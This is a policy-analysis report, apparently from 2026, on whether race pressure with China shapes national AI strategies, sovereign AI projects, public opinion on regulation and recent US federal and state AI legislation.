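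To compare the strategies' contents, Faveri and Bhasin excluded those that were not public or not in English. They counted each version of a country's strategy separately. This gave them 74 national documents, plus strategies from the European Union, the African Union and the Nordic-Baltic region.

They read every document for recurring goals, approaches and principles, and built a list of codes from these. They then reread the documents and marked each code 1 if present and 0 if absent, with a passage to support each decision. The paper describes no test of whether a second reader would assign the same codes.

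The number of coded documents peaks in 2019 and again in 2024. There are 3 from 2017, 5 from 2018, 18 from 2019, 9 from 2020, 11 from 2021, 5 from 2022, 6 from 2023, 12 from 2024 and 5 from 2025, for a total of 74. One chart gives 6 for 2025, which would make the total 75, so 5 is probably the right figure.

The selection of documents produces part of the apparent two-wave pattern, with peaks in 2019 and 2024, as a comparison of the coded documents with the number of countries that gained a strategy shows.

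| Period | Countries that gained a strategy | Documents coded |
|---|---|---|
| 2017–2020 | 49 | 35 |
| 2021–2022 | 19 | 16 |
| 2023–2025 | 27 | 23 |

About 12 countries a year published a first strategy up to 2020, and 9 or 10 a year did so afterwards, a fairly steady spread with no second peak. Faveri and Bhasin's totals point to a slight slowdown after 2020, although they write that publication sped up particularly then. Starting from the AI Index's lower figure for 2020 would make the later years look faster instead.

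The exclusions reduce coverage of the early period most. At least 14 of the 49 countries with a strategy by 2020 have no document from that period in the coded set. The paper says it left out 11 strategies because of their language, but the appendix marks 20 as non-English. Six of those 20 are from Spanish-speaking countries in Latin America and the Caribbean, and seven are from EU members. If the appendix is right, the findings provide very little evidence about Latin America.

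Counting updates has the opposite effect and raises the totals for later years, because a country needs a first strategy before it can update one. The 2024 peak includes updated strategies from Ireland, Italy, Spain and Sweden as well as first strategies from Nigeria and Zambia. According to the appendix, 63 countries had a public strategy in English, so about 11 of the 74 documents would be updates.

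### What the strategies contain

The table shows how many of the 74 documents contain some of the main elements.

| Element | Strategies |
|---|---|
| Support for national AI research | 71 |
| Ethical use of AI | 68 |
| Building national capacity | 61 |
| Becoming an AI leader | 59 |
| Human rights as a goal | 23 |
| National security as a goal | 15 |
| A focus on laws and regulation | fewer than 30 |
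| Public consultation | fewer than 30 |

The figure of 59 for AI leadership is limited evidence of race pressure, because the code also covers governments that want to lead their region or to lead in responsible AI. Kenya's 2025 strategy, for example, aims to make the country Africa's leading AI hub, which a government can want without fearing American or Chinese progress. The codebook has a separate goal, "Remain Competitive", that is closer to race pressure, but the paper gives no total for it.

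Radu's 2026 study of 25 countries also suggests that few governments expect to win the AI race. Only a minority say they aim to lead in technical standards or domestic hardware, and most defer to existing international standards. Still, Radu concludes that a "pro-innovation" approach dominates, in which the state helps companies grow and uses AI itself.

National security is a goal in only 15 strategies. This may understate governments' concern, because some address security in other documents. Faveri and Bhasin give the example of Canada's 2026 defence industrial strategy, which refers to AI throughout.

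Promising ethical AI is easy, even for a government that fears falling behind, so the ethics figure does not show that governments feel no race pressure. More specific principles are much less common. Human dignity appears in fewer than 35 strategies, as does diversity and inclusion. Faveri and Bhasin warn of "ethics washing", in which governments adopt the language of ethics without commitments to back it up.

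The strategies give laws and regulation little attention by comparison, which fits the idea that governments hold back rules, but the coding cannot show why. A zero might mean that the government rejected regulation, left it to another ministry or had not yet considered it, while a one might mean a promised bill or a general discussion of legal reform. The codes also do not record whether a government set a deadline, so they cannot show whether regulation was delayed.

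### Strategies and later laws

A strategy could take the place of a law if publishing it lets a government look active without binding anyone. It could also make a later law easier to pass, or have no effect on whether one passes.

In the early years, AI strategies came before AI laws. *Artificial intelligence, human rights, democracy, and the rule of law* (2021) reports on a consultation among members of the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation that is separate from the EU and has more members. Thirty member states had AI strategies or policies, but only four had adopted specific legal frameworks for AI, all about self-driving cars. Two more were working on rules for recruitment and automated decisions by public authorities.

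This snapshot does not show which governments had settled for a strategy alone and which had not yet legislated. The EU members among them later became subject to binding rules, but through the EU's AI Act rather than their national plans.

How early a country publishes an AI strategy seems to be a poor guide to how many AI laws it passes. Canada and China were among the first countries with a strategy, but they appear to have passed one AI law each from 2016 to 2025, according to Stanford HAI's count for the G20 countries. The United States, which still had no strategy in late 2018, passed 25 over the same period. South Korea had an early strategy and passed 17.

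The comparison is rough, however. Stanford HAI warns that one major law can matter more than dozens of narrow ones. The count also includes only bills that became law, whereas China regulates AI largely through rules issued by government agencies.

Sometimes the law comes before the strategy. Japan's 2025 AI law requires the government to draw up a basic plan for AI, and Malta updated its strategy to fit the EU's AI Act. Researchers who assumed that strategies always lead to laws would misread both cases.

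A country may also have a strategy and no AI law because it is following advice. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) recommends that governments first check how their existing laws apply to AI, then extend or clarify those laws where possible, and write new ones only for harms that are still not covered. A government that does this could go years without an AI law for reasons unrelated to foreign rivals.

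No published study appears to link the dates of national strategies to the dates of later laws. *The politics of AI governance*, a project at Cambridge's Bennett School, comes close. It examines why some governments move from broad principles to specific rules and others do not, but it gives no results yet.

Such a study would need to record what each government promised about laws in its strategy, any deadline it set, and what it then did. It would also need to compare similar countries with and without strategies. Otherwise, researchers might credit a strategy with a law that a rich country with a large civil service would have passed anyway. The passages that Faveri and Bhasin collected to support their codes would be a useful start.

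### Sovereign AI projects

The think tank CNAS keeps an index of government-backed sovereign AI projects. Its *Sovereign AI’s Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) reports 184 projects in 67 countries by the middle of 2026, up from one in January 2023. Governments launched half of these projects in the last twelve months of that period, with 51 in the second half of 2025 and 41 in the first half of 2026. Although launches slowed in 2026, there were still more in those six months than in all of 2024.

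In 2023 the index covered 16 governments, mostly wealthy ones in Europe, East Asia and the Gulf. The ten countries added in 2026 are all low- or middle-income. Four are in Asia (Nepal, Pakistan, Cambodia and the Philippines), three in Latin America and the Caribbean (Uruguay, Paraguay and the Dominican Republic), two in Africa (Ghana and Egypt) and one in Oceania (Papua New Guinea). A country can start such a project without a strategy. According to Faveri and Bhasin's list, Cambodia and Papua New Guinea were still writing their strategies, and Paraguay had none.

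Most countries in the index have few projects, and 40 percent have only one. Ten countries account for nearly 40 percent of all projects, led by India with 11. Data centres and other computing infrastructure made up 80 percent of new projects in the first half of 2026, while projects to build national datasets made up only 5 percent.

CNAS attributes the growth to rapid progress in AI and anxiety about depending on foreign technology. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* describes a fear that the US government could use a "kill switch" to cut off access to American models. This fear overlaps with race pressure, since a country depends on foreign AI only if another country is ahead. But a government with this fear wants a supply of AI that nobody can cut off, which is a more modest aim than leading the race.

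The models governments fund fit this more modest aim. Most of those with known origins are adapted from foreign models that anyone can download, and three-fifths of these foreign models are American. About 40 percent of model projects now start from scratch, but the results are far behind the leading systems. Roughly two-thirds have fewer than 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), compared with 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3, a Chinese model.

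Switzerland's Apertus is one of the models built from scratch. It is much less capable overall than the best models, but the canton of Ticino adapted it to translate confidential documents, and the adapted version does this better than one of Meta's models. The canton gained control over sensitive texts, which has little to do with overtaking the United States or China.

It is unclear how sovereign AI affects regulation. A government that has invested in a national model might hesitate to burden it with rules, or it might pass rules to gain control. Stanford HAI counts laws and other measures that require data to stay in a country or restrict its transfer abroad. By 2024, East Asia and the Pacific had 77, sub-Saharan Africa 71, and Europe and Central Asia 66, compared with 3 in North America. The steepest growth began around 2016, so sovereign AI projects did not cause it. But these measures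 show that governments worried about foreign technology sometimes regulate more.

The projects can also be a poor use of money. The *World Development Report 2026* chapter *AI’s Political Impact* warns that AI sovereignty could become a "development trap". A country with its own data centre still needs foreign chips and software. If many countries build separate systems, each loses the savings from scale and has less to spend on health or education.

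### Why governments follow one another

Policy diffusion is the spread of a policy as earlier choices by some governments influence the choices of others. It can happen through competition, learning, imitation, or outside pressure and help. Only competition involves a fear of falling behind, so the claim about race pressure depends partly on how much of the spread competition explains.

#### Competition and rankings

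A government competes when it publishes a strategy to avoid losing investment, skilled workers or prestige to countries that already have one. *Strategic AI Governance* notes that leading nations use international competition rhetorically in their strategies. This shows that governments find the argument useful, but not that competition led them to publish a strategy.

Countries also compete in rankings such as the Government AI Readiness Index, in which the British consultancy Oxford Insights scores how prepared governments are to use AI. For several years the index gave points for having published a national AI strategy, so a government could move up by publishing one, even if it never carried it out. Some governments may have published strategies partly for this reason.

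Rankings also create competition where there may have been none. If every country improves equally, no country rises, and one that improves more slowly than its neighbours falls in the ranking. A minister may then have to explain the fall to the press even though the country's services got better.

A high score is also weak evidence of performance. Stanford HAI, which uses Oxford Insights' data to map the spread of national AI strategies, warns that the strategies show "policy intent" rather than progress.

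Competing for a higher rank need not delay regulation, though. Countries have also earned points on the Oxford Insights index for data protection laws and ethical principles, so governments could raise their scores by adopting some kinds of rules. Showing that rankings delay regulation would require a case in which a government held back a rule because it expected the rule to lower its rank.

#### Learning

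Governments learn from each other by studying what others did and copying what worked. J.P. Singh of George Mason University leads a team that used software to find common topics in more than 70 national strategies. In Arab News' *AI's shadow global governance*, Singh writes that EU countries form one group, concerned with balancing competitiveness and ethics, and Latin American countries form another, which builds on existing digital infrastructure. Spain belongs to both. Neither the United States nor China fits in a group, and each focuses on global dominance, research and scientific expertise.

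Singh sees the groups as evidence that countries learn from one another. Spain's position supports this, since Spain has close ties to both regions and does not compete with Latin America for leadership in AI. But shared vocabulary does not show who learned from whom, or whether anyone checked that the borrowed policy worked.

Timing is a problem for the learning explanation too. The number of new strategies peaked in 2019, only two years after Canada published its own. Few governments can have known by then whether Canada's plan had succeeded. Learning from results is more plausible for the updated strategies of the 2020s.

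#### Imitation

Imitation means copying a policy because respected governments have it, without much evidence that it works. Faveri and Bhasin write that a strategy must now include research support and ethical use to be credible. Sixty-eight strategies promise ethical AI but fewer than 35 mention human dignity, as one would expect if many governments had copied the general language and left out the details.

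The African Union's strategy may have served as a model in this way. Faveri and Bhasin compared it with member states' strategies and found a closer match than between regional and national strategies in the EU or the Nordic-Baltic region. They suggest that many African governments have few AI specialists and so rely on the African Union's strategy as a template.

The dates don't fully support this. The African Union adopted its strategy in July 2024, after Mauritius (2018) and Rwanda (2023) had published theirs, so it cannot have been the template for those two. Its writers may have drawn on the national strategies instead, or national and continental officials may have had the same advisers. Faveri and Bhasin acknowledge that the causes of convergence remain "underexplored".

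#### Outside pressure and help

Several organisations help governments write AI strategies. The World Bank has published a handbook, *Devising a Strategic Approach to Artificial Intelligence*. Japan's aid agency, JICA, helps partner countries design and implement their strategies, as BCG and JICA's *Building Blocks for National AI Strategy and Implementation* explains. BCG is a consulting firm that advises companies and governments, so it may gain business when a government decides to invest in AI.

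How early a government regulates AI may depend on whose advice it takes. The Tony Blair Institute's *Delivering AI Impact* tells political leaders in poorer countries that they can use AI to "leapfrog" slower systems if they commit to it. *World Development Report 2026* also encourages them to adopt AI but recommends a precautionary approach, with safeguards in place before harm spreads.

*Who Can Change Course?* (2026) cites earlier research by Radu that identified "hybrid governance" in national strategies, meaning that public bodies and private firms set priorities and oversight together. Stanford HAI reports that OpenAI has made agreements to build computing infrastructure with countries such as India, Norway and the United Arab Emirates, and that Nvidia builds "AI factories" with local telecoms companies. A government that needs such a partner has a reason to avoid rules the partner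 dislikes, even if it isn't trying to beat other countries.

Powerful states can have a similar effect. The United States promotes exports of complete American AI systems to allies, and China finances data centres and networks abroad. *AI's Political Impact* argues that a country's dependence on a larger partner can shape its choices even if the partner never threatens it. In 2025 the United States launched the Pax Silica initiative to secure supply chains for AI. Most of the countries that have signed its declaration have defence ties with the United States and count it among their main export markets, though they may also have signed to attract investment.

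Such ties were associated with the timing of rules in an older case, the Cartagena Protocol, an international agreement on the safety of genetically modified organisms. Countries closer to the EU were more likely to ratify it early, while those closer to the United States ratified it later or not at all. If AI follows this pattern, a small country might regulate late because its main partner prefers fewer rules, not because it fears falling behind.

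### Why similar texts do not prove competition

Similar strategies can result from any of the four mechanisms, or from none of them. After 2017, governments faced the same technology at the same time, and many would have decided to fund research and train workers without reading another country's plan.

How similar the strategies look also depends on how they are compared. Dutton measured how much emphasis each government gave to each policy area and found that nearly all of the first 18 strategies were unique. Faveri and Bhasin recorded only whether an element was present, so a single passage could count as much as a whole chapter, and the strategies looked much more alike.

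Similarity between strategies also does not show that they have converged, which would mean that they started from different positions and moved closer together. The goals of building capacity and becoming a leader were common in every year from 2017, so much of the similarity was there from the start. Faveri and Bhasin plotted totals for each year rather than percentages, because some years had so few strategies that percentages would mislead. A code can therefore appear to become more popular just because governments published more documents that year.

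Direct comparisons of the United States and China suggest that competition is not what makes AI policies similar. Lin Zhu and colleagues analysed 200 American and Chinese AI policy documents from 2016 to July 2024, according to the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy's *Beyond the AI Cold War*. They found that the national governments were moving in different directions, while local governments in the two countries were arriving at similar solutions. Local governments are unlikely to be racing each other for AI supremacy, so their policies may be similar because they face similar problems.

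Competition can also make texts differ, since a country may seek a niche its rivals have overlooked. Researchers looking for signs of competition should therefore find timing and reasons more useful than similarities between texts. If competition drives the spread, a government should be more likely to publish or change its strategy soon after a close economic rival does than after an equally prominent country it does not compete with. Internal papers or ministers' statements should also refer to that rival.

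## What the public says when rivalry is set against regulation

An elected government might hold back AI rules because its voters fear falling behind, even if its ministers do not. For that to happen, voters would have to care more about the race than about having rules. Nearly all the relevant surveys come from the United States. They find that many Americans want their country to lead in AI, but that most also want more regulation. When pollsters make people choose between the two, more people usually choose regulation.

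### An early experiment with race messages

Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reported an experiment on 2,000 Americans, with funding from Good Ventures and the Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence Fund. All participants read that an "AI arms race" between the United States and China was beginning, with billions of dollars going into surveillance, autonomous weapons and cyber operations. About a quarter read nothing more. The rest each read one of three further messages, chosen at random:

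- **Nationalist.** The United States should invest much more to stay ahead of China. A leaked memo from a senior National Security Council official compared China's effort to the Manhattan Project.
- **War risk.** A race could lead to catastrophic accidents with weapons that neither side fully controls. Elon Musk called competition for AI superiority the most likely cause of a third world war.
- **Common humanity.** This message gave the same warning about accidents, but quoted Stephen Hawking, who said that researchers could still create AI "for the good of the world".

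Participants then rated two statements. One was that the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, even if this made the arms race worse. The other was that it should work hard to cooperate with China, even if this meant giving up some American advantages. The percentages below are sums of the answers in the Center for the Governance of AI's *Topline questionnaire*. The remaining participants were neutral or unsure.

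| Message | More military AI: agree | More military AI: disagree | Cooperate with China: agree | Cooperate with China: disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 14% | 49% | 16% |
| Nationalist | 48% | 17% | 46% | 19% |
| War risk | 46% | 20% | 50% | 16% |
| Common humanity | 50% | 13% | 51% | 15% |

The nationalist message, which is closest to what politicians say about the race, did not increase support for military AI. Only the war-risk message had a clear effect. It lowered the share who agreed with more military investment by three percentage points and raised the share who disagreed by six. The Center for the Governance of AI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, a chapter of the same report, describes this effect as a 27 percent decrease in agreement, which does not mean 27 percentage points.

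With about 500 people in each group, chance alone could produce a gap of up to six points between two shares near 50 percent. The nationalist message may therefore have had a modest effect that the experiment was too small to detect. All four groups also first read that an arms race was beginning, so the experiment measured the effect of adding an argument to talk of a race, not the effect of the talk itself.

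Neither statement was about domestic rules for companies. The closest was a mention of common US-Chinese safety standards as one example of cooperation. Elsewhere in the survey, 84 percent of those asked about AI agreed that it needs careful management, but Zhang and Dafoe did not test whether the race messages changed that view. No later published experiment appears to have shown a race argument to only some participants and then asked all of them about domestic AI rules, so the evidence comes from ordinary polls, in which everyone gets the same question.

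### How much Americans care about leading

RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports a spring 2025 survey of 2,000 Americans. RAND, a research organisation, started the project itself and funded it from operating income and donations. Respondents rated how important it was for the United States to be the world leader in developing and using AI, from 0 (unimportant) to 10 (critical to the national interest). Thirty-seven percent answered 10, and 72 percent answered 6 or more. Answers were almost identical on how concerned they would be if China became the leader.

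Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reported less dramatic results a year later, from the centre's survey of 3,488 adults between 22 and 28 June 2026. Forty-three percent said it was extremely or very important for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI, 34 percent said it was somewhat important, and 22 percent said it was not too or not at all important.

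This does not necessarily mean that people had changed their minds. RAND's 72 percent includes everyone who answered above the midpoint of the scale, and 77 percent of Pew's respondents thought leadership was at least somewhat important. RAND concludes that the public wants winning the race to be a top national priority, but it did not ask people to rank AI leadership against anything else.

The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC did ask about other goals in their own poll of 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September 2026. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. About half said so of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China.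 *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) adds that Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers about innovation but differed more over competition with other countries. This suggests that people see advancing American technology and beating other countries as different goals.

A poll reported in March 2026 also found more support for AI guardrails and copyright protection than for the view that America must lead China in technology (Jones, 2026, *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*). The Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organisations, commissioned the poll. Its members include actors, musicians and writers whose work AI threatens, so it had an interest in the result.

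Many Americans also believe their country is already behind. In Pew's survey, 36 percent thought China was more advanced in AI and 12 percent thought the United States was, while a third were not sure. Zhang and Dafoe had found a milder version of this belief. Half their participants rated American AI research and the other half rated Chinese research. In the first group, 46 percent rated the research above average or best in the world, compared with 53 percent in the second. If the fear of being behind turned people against regulation, many Americans should oppose it.

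### Wanting the lead and the rules

There is little evidence of what the public says when rivalry is set against regulation. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in October 2026 that two-thirds of Americans wanted more regulation. Navigator also publishes guidance on political messaging. The table shows Navigator's question beside Pew's.

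| | Question about leadership | Question about rules |
|---|---|---|
| **Pollster** | Pew Research Center, June 2026 | Navigator Research, October 2026 |
| **Subject** | How important it is for the US to be the world's leader in developing AI | Whether people want more or less regulation of AI |
| **All** | 43% extremely or very important, 34% somewhat | 66% more, 12% less |
| **Republicans** | 54% extremely or very important | 61% more |
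| **Democrats** | 34% extremely or very important | 74% more |

Seventy-seven percent of Americans think leadership in AI is at least somewhat important, and 66 percent want more regulation. If both results hold for the same population, at least 43 percent hold both views, since the two shares add up to 143 percent.

Surveys that put both subjects to the same people confirm the overlap. In March 2025 the polling firm Change Research found majority support among 2,299 registered voters for keeping America's lead and slowing China's progress, and for stricter AI rules at home. In Zhang and Dafoe's experiment, answers to the statements on military investment and cooperation were almost unrelated. The Center for the Governance of AI's *Additional data analysis results* gives a correlation of −0.05, where −1 would mean that everyone who favoured one policy opposed the other. Among people who had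 read the war-risk message it was −0.12, so even they rarely saw the two as alternatives.

People can consistently want both rules and the lead if they doubt that rules would make their country lose it. Neither question in the table mentions a trade-off, so respondents can also ask for both without considering whether they conflict. Some pollsters have tried to rule this out by making people choose between them.

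### When people have to choose

In June 2024 the AI Policy Institute, a US nonprofit that campaigns for more cautious AI development, commissioned a poll of 1,040 Americans. In one question, respondents chose between "taking a careful controlled approach" and going at full speed so that the United States would be the first country to have extremely powerful AI. TIME reported that 75 percent of Democrats and 75 percent of Republicans preferred the careful approach.

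The wording favored the cautious option. It offered speed as the only argument for the other option, but described caution as preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the United States, so a respondent worried about China had a reason to choose caution.

Change Research asked about the trade-off more directly when it surveyed 2,702 registered voters from 3 to 7 April 2026. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority preferred stricter AI rules even if these might give China the lead. Republicans were more opposed to regulation than other voters, but even when the question mentioned the possible loss to China, more of them favoured regulation than opposed it. The firm's March 2025 survey had found a similar majority for stricter rules even if they made American companies less competitive.

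Swartz, the firm's head of product, names no client for the surveys and gives neither the percentages nor the exact wording of the trade-off questions. It is therefore unclear how large the majority was and how much the wording contributed to it. Change Research had also found wide pessimism about AI in a February 2026 poll of 1,741 voters. Among the 70 percent who expected AI to change their lives within five years, more expected a change for the worse (43 percent) than for the better (25 percent). People who expect little good from a technology may not feel they are giving up much by accepting a slower pace.

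By contrast, respondents to a September 2026 poll by the news outlet Politico were split on whether it was acceptable to slow down and perhaps fall behind to reduce the risk of AI destroying humanity, even though 63% saw a real possibility of that happening. Goddard (2026) writes in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* that Trump's voters were especially likely to put keeping the lead first.

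Politico asked about slowing down, while Change Research asked about stricter rules. A person can favour safety tests for new models and still not want American companies to go slower than Chinese ones. The mention of falling behind may also matter. *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that in a Reuters/Ipsos poll from the same month, more than half said slowing AI development would be good. Because the two polls differed in more than one way, comparing them cannot establish how much the fear of China reduces support. That would require an experiment that varied only the mention of falling behind.

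Forced-choice questions also assume that regulation might make the country lose its lead, which politicians dispute. Respondents who think it would not must still answer as if it might. Nor do the questions define "falling behind", which could mean that American models come out a few months after Chinese ones or that China gains a permanent military advantage. Many voters might accept the first but not the second, and none of these polls separates them.

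### Support for rules in seven countries

The polls on the trade-off with China are all American. For other countries, the best available evidence on support for rules is a survey in *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026). The panel company Dynata surveyed 14,239 people for it in December 2025, with at least 2,000 in each of seven countries. Respondents first rated their agreement that "AI requires regulation" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

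| Country | Average support for regulation |
|---|---|
| China | 5.59 |
| United Kingdom | 5.54 |
| United States | 5.40 |
| Germany | 5.30 |
| Brazil | 5.28 |
| South Africa | 5.07 |
| India | 4.77 |

All seven averages are above the neutral point of 4, and the two countries at the centre of the race both rank in the top three. The ranking deserves little weight, however, because Chinese participants also rated every specific proposal higher, which Lundgren and Tallberg attribute to how people use rating scales rather than to stronger views.

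The main part of the study was a conjoint experiment. In this method, people choose between packages whose features vary randomly and independently, so researchers can work out how much each feature affects the choice. Each participant saw nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing or in warfare. Each proposal aimed to strengthen either "people's safety against AI harms" or technological innovation. Governments or technology firms would write it, and it would apply nationally or internationally.

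People chose safety proposals 12 percentage points more often than innovation proposals. The preferences on the other two features, for governments and for international rules, were about a quarter as large. The 12-point gap somewhat understates the preference for safety, because both proposals had the same aim in about 43 percent of pairs. When the aims differed, people chose safety an estimated 60 percent of the time.

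The preference for safety was strongest in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States and more modest in India. In China it was too small to distinguish reliably from chance. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in China and India care more about growth from technology. Race pressure among the public could also explain the weak preference in China, but it should then have weakened the preference in the United States too, and it did not.

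The results for warfare also suggest that the public does not put the race first. Before choosing, participants read about both the battlefield advantages of AI and its dangers. Their preference for safety was still about as strong as it was for AI at work, and their preference for international rules was stronger. However, the proposals did not mention a rival or ask people to accept a military disadvantage. Participants also could not choose to have no rules or to wait, so the experiment cannot measure support for delay.

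### From opinion to votes and laws

A majority in a poll puts little pressure on legislators if the issue does not affect how people vote. In a July 2026 survey of voters published by Puck (2026), 2 percent named AI as the most important issue facing the country and 4 percent put it first or second. In *The public wants a say in AI development*, Gold (2026) reports that 1,502 registered voters polled in September ranked AI last of 13 issues they cared about. The poll was conducted for a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, a candidate for Congress whom the AI industry had campaigned against, so its sponsor had reason to hope for a higher ranking.

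Voters who do care about AI rules also have no obvious party to reward. In the AP-NORC poll, 67 percent disapproved of how Trump was handling AI, but only 23 percent trusted the Democrats more on the issue. Twenty-one percent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports that a New York Times/Siena poll in the same month gave Republicans a small lead. A legislator who blocks a popular AI bill may therefore lose few votes, so lobbyists, or the legislator's own fear of China, may have more influence on the decision.

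US voters see a gap between the AI regulation they want and what politicians do. *Most US Voters Want Strong AI Regulation* (MediaPost, 2026) reports a Harris poll for a Harvard centre in which 74 percent of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI. *Most Say Trump, Congress Don't Take AI Risks Seriously* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which most voters wanted new rules and thought that neither the administration nor Congress took the risks seriously enough.

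These figures make it unlikely that American politicians are holding back AI rules because the public demands it. The timing is further evidence, since Navigator found that support for more regulation rose by six points between December 2025 and October 2026, when Trump put off his order on testing new models. But support for "regulation" is not support for any particular bill, and it could shrink once voters heard what a bill would cost.

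Policymakers may also think differently from the average voter. Lundgren and Tallberg found that participants with high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs had a weaker preference for safety over innovation than others did. Legislators and their advisers mostly come from this group, though the study did not survey them. Politicians may also worry that future voters could blame them more for losing the race than current voters blame them for not regulating. None of these polls included a question about whom people would blame if China pulled ahead.

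## United States: the race argument in speeches, lobbying and law

Since January 2025, the president, the vice-president and the speaker of the House have all publicly cited the race with China as a reason not to regulate AI. California and New York still passed laws on advanced AI in that period. Members of Congress have also used the race to argue for more rules, proposing new limits on chip sales to keep China behind.

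### A policy of dominance

Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025. Three days later he signed a replacement, which made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". He ordered officials to find and undo any measures under Biden's order that stood in the way, and to write an action plan within 180 days. The Republican Party had promised the repeal before this language of dominance appeared, in its platform of July 2024. In the platform, the party said Biden's order hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas, but did not give China as a reason for repealing it.

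In February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told an international AI summit in Paris that he had come to talk about opportunity rather than safety. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety", he said, and he warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He also gave a reason unrelated to foreign rivals, that established companies may ask for safety rules to protect themselves from competitors. A year later the head of the White House science office described the Paris speech as an attempt to turn the conversation "from safety to opportunity" (Kratsios 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*).

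Companies made similar arguments in March 2025, when the White House asked for comments on its action plan. OpenAI proposed that companies working voluntarily with the federal government be exempt from state AI laws, so that China would not benefit from the burden those laws put on American developers. It also wanted permission to train models on copyrighted material. It wrote that "the race for AI is effectively over" if Chinese developers could use such data and American ones could not.

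Google also asked the federal government to override state laws on the most advanced models, and complained that policymakers had paid too much attention to AI's risks. It objected to Biden's chip export rules because they burdened American cloud providers, so it was invoking national competitiveness against rules designed to hold China back.

Under the July 2025 action plan, federal agencies were to consider a state's AI rules when awarding money. The companies wanted this, but they may not have persuaded anyone, since several of the officials in charge came from the same investment firms and start-ups and may already have agreed.

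### Attempts to block state laws

Federal preemption blocks or overrides state laws. Because Congress had passed no general AI law, preemption in 2025 would have left many uses of AI without specific rules. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, recommended preemption to Congress in a hearing statement, citing almost 1,000 pending state and local AI proposals. It warned that "China wins" if "fear-based policies" hold back American AI.

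On 22 May 2025 the House of Representatives passed, by one vote, a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws on AI models, AI systems and automated decisions for ten years. While the Senate was considering the ban, Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued against it in a newspaper article. According to The Hill's *Anthropic CEO: GOP AI regulation proposal ‘too blunt’*, he said the ban was meant to avoid a patchwork of inconsistent state laws and to protect America's ability to compete with China. He called these motives understandable but a ten-year ban "far too blunt an instrument". On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

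The ban's scope suggests that competition with China was not its only purpose. It would have covered state rules on software that screens job applicants or sets rents, which have little to do with whether an American or a Chinese laboratory builds the best model. Companies that sell such software would have saved money by not having to follow different rules in different states.

In late 2025 Republican leaders tried to attach preemption to the annual defence bill, and failed again. Trump then acted without Congress, issuing an order on 11 December 2025. It stated that American AI companies must be free of cumbersome regulation to win, and that state laws stood in their way. The order created a task force in the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money. It also called for a draft law that would override state AI rules, except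 those on child safety.

An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that the privacy group EPIC has contested every federal move to preempt state AI laws since that December.

In June 2026, two members of Congress, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, published a draft proposal that combined federal oversight of the most advanced models with a three-year preemption of state AI laws. *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the draft would also have written existing federal programmes into law. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group objected that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

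An account of the negotiations by LawAI, a legal research institute, gives little evidence that the race was the motive. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption. Trahan, the Democratic sponsor, wrote that she was motivated by the announcement of Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic that could find and exploit security holes in software.

On 23 July Obernolte, Trahan and four co-sponsors introduced the draft's core provisions, on oversight of frontier models (the most capable at any given time), as the FRONTIER Act. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the bill, points out that this came only seven weeks after the 269-page draft, which is fast for Congress. But by early December the bill had not become law.

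### State laws that passed anyway

In September 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, California's first attempt to regulate frontier models, after a campaign against it that included warnings about China. In his veto message, he objected that the bill singled out the largest models whether or not they were used in risky settings, and he did not repeat the warnings about China.

Legislators responded with milder bills. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, compared bills in California, New York and Michigan and found that they focused more on transparency than on liability. All three would have required large developers to publish their safety and security protocols, including how they assess risks and plan to test their models.

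Newsom signed California's version, SB 53, in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents to the state, or face fines of up to $1 million. California passed SB 53 despite the threat of federal preemption, although it requires less than SB 1047 would have.

New York's RAISE Act was more clearly both delayed and weakened. The legislature passed it in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, days after Trump's order against state laws, but only once legislators had agreed to amend it. The amendments cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million and moved the starting date from 90 days after signature to 1 January 2027. Hochul presented the result as a common standard with California. The aim of matching California and lobbying by technology companies,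 which had opposed the original bill, each explain the changes at least as well as fear of China does.

In August 2025 Colorado postponed its AI Act for the first time, by five months to June 2026. The 2024 law covers AI used in high-stakes decisions such as hiring and lending. The dispute was mostly about what the law would cost businesses and the state, and legislators delayed it because they could not agree on a rewrite.

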